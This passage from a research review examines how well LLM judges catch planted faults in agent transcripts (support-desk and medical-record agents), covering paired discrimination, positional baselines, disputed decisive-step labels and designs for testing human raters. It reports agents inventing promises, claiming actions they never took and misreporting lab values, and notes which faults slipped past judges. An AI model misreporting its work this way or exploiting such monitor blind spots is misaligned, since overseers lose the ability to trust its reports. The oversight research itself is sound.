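The judge was reacting to the kind of request. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but only 10 of the 66 in which the agent passed the case to a person. Its recall was 74% and 76% on the two fault types that occurred only in refund runs, and 34% on the other two, which occurred in runs of every kind. Someone who saw only the recall figures might conclude that the judge was good at catching refunds of the wrong amount.

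*Paired discrimination* corrects for this by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

For example, one of the two remaining fault types was an invented promise at the end of the reply, which the reply-only judge could see. Its verdicts on 50 pairs were:

| | Clean original flagged | Clean original passed |
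|---|---|---|
| Faulty run flagged | 15 | 10 |
| Faulty run passed | 2 | 23 |

The judge's recall was 50% (25 of 50), but it also flagged 34% of the originals (17 of 50), so its paired discrimination was only 0.16. Paired discrimination was zero for the four types that left the reply unchanged.

The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. The extra information and the instructions both mattered. When Mohammadi later showed the model every step but asked it only about the reply, its discrimination on these faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

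Even the step-checking judge missed most of the invented promises. It caught the promise of a €10 voucher all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three promises only once in 42 cases. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records, and the judge approved the run with a confidence of 0.92.

Llama 3.1 8B would have been the best judge by recall alone, because it flagged 99% of the faulty runs. But it also flagged every clean run, so its paired discrimination was slightly below zero.

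These results come from a very simple setting. The runs were short, faults occurred one at a time, and three quarters of the transcripts contained a fault. The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of its flags would be correct.

Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. When Qwen2.5 14B itself worked as the agent on 60 requests, automatic checks found 13 bad runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of these, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The planted stops ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the request, while the seven real ones that the judge missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution.

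### Planted faults in medical records

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same method on agents that look up simulated patient records and place orders. Ghafouri started with 193 clean runs, 137 by real agents and the rest scripted, and planted 416 faults in them, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check. Another 60 runs had harmless edits, such as a different order of fields in a form, to test whether judges reacted to any change.

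Six open models judged the runs. The table shows their average results when they had instructions to check each step.

| What the judge saw | Discrimination, answer unchanged | Discrimination, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the data the tools returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
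| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When judges saw only the final answer, they could not recognise even the faults that changed it, probably because a wrong laboratory value can look as plausible as the right one. With the full transcript, misreported values were still the hardest fault to catch, with a discrimination of 0.45. Discrimination on these faults was 0.18 higher when judges did not see the agent's reasoning, possibly because the agent's explanation made the wrong value seem credible.

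Some judges noticed a fault and approved the run anyway. Ghafouri reviewed 40 approvals and found nine in which the judge had noted in the explanation that the reported value contradicted the patient's record. Giving these judges more evidence would not help, but clearer instructions about what counts as a failure might.

These runs were also short, with at most eight rounds of tool use. The results therefore show that judges can connect an answer with a tool result from a few steps earlier, but not that they could do so across 148 steps.

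### Rules that ignore the transcript

An overseer can also get undeserved credit for saying where a fault is. If most of the labelled faults are in the same place, an overseer who always names that place will score well without reading the output.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* examined agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. Most of the failed runs ended with the agent giving up. The researchers labelled the action that made success impossible as the decisive step. If no action had done so because the agent merely gave up, they labelled the point where it gave up, which was usually the last step. On three sets of failed runs, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

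GPT-4o did worse than this rule on all three sets. It tended to look for an early cause, which is a reasonable reading of the question. Its prompt did not explain that the label for these runs marked the point where the agent gave up. To test how much this mattered, the researchers gave another model, Mistral Small 24B, prompts with and without the explanation.

| Agent in the failed runs | Always the last step | Judge without the explanation | Judge with the explanation |
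|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 88% | 41% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, airline | 67% | 5% | 31% |

For the smaller agent's runs, almost the whole gap came from a misunderstanding about the label. For the larger agent's runs, the judge still did much worse than the rule after the explanation, so the misunderstanding accounted for only part of the gap.

The researchers recommend reporting how much a judge improves on the best rule of this kind:

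positional lift = judge's accuracy − accuracy of the best rule that uses only position

How far a method outperforms simple rules depends on which rules the comparison includes. On the shorter runs in Who&When, FALAT scores 46%. The best of three simple rules (always naming the first, middle or last step) is right about 16% of the time, so FALAT beats it by about 30 percentage points. But always naming the second step is right 26% of the time, which reduces FALAT's lead to 20 points. That rule also slightly beats the best method in the original Who&When study, which scored 25%.

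Trivial rules can also do well at identifying failed runs. In pairs of one failed and one successful run, the run with more steps was the failed one about 72% of the time. Mistral Small 24B's ratings of the same runs were no better than chance. Success depended on the final state of a database that the model could not inspect, and successful runs sometimes ended with the same polite hand-off as failed ones.

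### Disputes over the decisive step

A judge's accuracy also depends on whether the labels are right. *Structural Baselines Matter* replayed 596 failed runs up to each step and checked whether correct actions from there could still have made the run succeed. Only 66 runs (11%) had a step after which they could not. In most of the other runs, the label recorded a convention about where to put the blame. On 38 failures with a verified decisive step, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time, about the same as random guessing (42.5%).

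Benchmarks differ in which steps they label as errors, so a judge that follows one benchmark's convention perfectly could fail a test based on another's. Suppose one agent misreads a hotel price at step 3, and a second agent, whose job is to check prices, approves it at step 5. Who&When labels the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, which is step 3. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would label step 5, because the run could still recover until the checker missed the error. AgentProcessBench marks every step that relies on the wrong price.

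Real transcripts produce the same kind of disagreement. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues compared the earliest fault in each of 88 runs with the step that Who&When's human annotators labelled decisive. The fault came before the labelled step in 37 runs, typically by three steps. It came at the same step in 40 runs and later in 11. When the fault came earlier, it was usually a wrong assumption in the agent's plan, which the agent acted on at the labelled step.

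A judge that reproduced these earliest faults exactly would therefore match only 40 of the 88 human labels (45%). A score this low can thus be consistent with a good understanding of the runs. The mismatch doesn't show that the human labels are wrong, because the two sets of labels are answers to different questions, and the earliest faults came from a single reading by Claude, with no human check.

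Wang and colleagues also found failures that no agent caused directly. In 26 of Who&When's 58 longer runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent coordinating the others. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25 runs, so a judge that correctly reported the crash would lose points.

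Experts disagree even when they follow the same instructions. In the first round of labelling for *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, chance-corrected agreement on the decisive step was 0.64. Three experts annotated 289 transcripts for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), and disagreed about which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers either order acceptable.

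Therefore, In and colleagues keep all the experts' answers and rank each step by how many experts chose it. They found that models matched the experts' views well when the models could answer several times, and they argue that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. This is a fair criticism of exact-step accuracy. But allowing more guesses and more right answers also raises a random guesser's score, so these results need a trivial baseline just as much.

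### Labels from model judges

Human labels are expensive, and some researchers get most of theirs from models. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 1,496 failed runs to train a system to find the decisive step. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each read the whole transcript and named a step. All three named the same step for 766 runs, and two of the three agreed for another 346. The researchers kept the models' label for those 1,112 runs and sent the other 384 to manual review.

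Models share some mistakes, such as blaming the step where a problem becomes visible. Three models that do this will agree on the wrong step, and those runs will never reach a human reviewer. Agreement would be strong evidence if the models' mistakes were unrelated, because the failed runs averaged 26 steps and two models that guessed wrong at random would seldom pick the same one.

Jin and colleagues used these labels only to train ReCast, so the labels do not inflate its main results. They tested ReCast against human labels on Who&When, where it found the decisive step in 45% of the shorter runs and 33% of the longer ones. Any mistakes it learned from the three models would tend to lower those scores. If the same models had labeled the test runs, the accuracy would partly measure how closely ReCast imitated them.

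ReCast scored much higher, 91%, on Who&When Pro, whose creators planted an error in each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed. The labels there are more certain, but the higher score does not prove that disputed labels caused the lower scores elsewhere. ReCast had also trained on other runs from Who&When Pro, the runs averaged only six steps, and planted errors may stand out more than an agent's own mistakes.

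### A sound test of human raters

A test of human raters could use the same paired design. It should include all three kinds of flaw, because a rater who is good at spotting a sixth finger may be poor at noticing that a face has slowly changed. Each flawed item also needs a control that differs from it as little as possible:

| Kind of flaw | Flawed version | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Buried, video | A hand has six fingers for five frames | The same hand, edited for the same five frames but with five fingers |
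| Relational, video | A red mug is blue after the camera turns away and back | The mug is blue throughout |
| Relational, transcript | The agent emails a supplier after an instruction to contact nobody outside the company | The same email, after an instruction that allows it |
| Cumulative, transcript | Twenty revisions each remove a reservation about the bridge | Twenty revisions remove points for and against it equally |

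The controls should be edited too, because software can leave blur or other marks in a video, and raters could learn to spot those marks instead of the flaw. Each rater should see only one version of an item, since someone who remembers the red mug from one version would easily spot the blue one in another. The tester would then compare how often different groups of raters flagged each version.

Pairing also helps when the original is imperfect. GeneVA's annotators marked about one artifact per generated video, so clean clips may be hard to find. Some raters would flag both versions because of an existing flaw, and the subtraction removes those flags.

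The tester should place flaws at different points in the output and in the session, so that each one comes early for some raters and late for others. For relational flaws, the tester should also vary the distance between the two moments. An instruction three steps before the email tests a rater's memory much less than one 148 steps before it.

Planted flaws should be as rare as flaws in the real work, because people miss more flaws when they are rare. Testing at a low rate takes many viewings. If 100 raters each watched 200 clips and 1% were flawed, they would see a flawed clip only 200 times in total. A recall of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, or 12 for each of the three kinds of flaw, even before allowing for differences between raters. At 30 seconds per clip, each rater would need 100 minutes, but 200 transcripts at 45 minutes each would take 150 hours.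 For transcripts, it may be more practical to test two higher rates, such as 10% and 50%, and measure how much recall drops at the lower one.

Raters should also say where each flaw is, so that lucky guesses don't count as catches. They should give their confidence in every verdict, including approvals. If they are less confident when they approve flawed items than when they approve sound ones, they have picked up some sign of the flaw, and asking them to report doubts should raise recall. If they are equally confident in both cases, they probably need a different way of viewing the output.

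Several of the experiments already described meet some of these conditions:

| Experiment | Conditions it meets | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues, code from an agent | Known defects, sound code for comparison, confidence | A third of tasks had a silent defect, each within one short function |
| Fregnan and colleagues, code review | Planted bugs in varied positions | Every review had two bugs, both buried |
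| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study of agent transcripts | Right answers for comparison, confidence | Half of the answers were wrong, and only 12 people took part |
| Hands and Avons, television pictures | Planted faults of varied position and length | Viewers rated quality instead of looking for flaws |
| Song and Wolfe, road hazards | Rare targets, clips without hazards | Clips lasted a third of a second and were not AI-generated |
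| Mohammadi, support desk | Planted faults, clean originals, confidence | No human raters, and faults were common |
| Ghafouri, medical records | Planted faults, clean originals, harmless edits, confidence | No human raters, and runs were short |

None of these experiments meets all the conditions, and none included planted cumulative flaws. The two with paired originals tested only models. For transcripts, the closest starting point is the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, but it would need longer material, rarer defects and a sound version of every defective task. For video, a tester could plant flaws of known length in clips like GeneVA's, which would also show how long a flaw must last before most people notice it.
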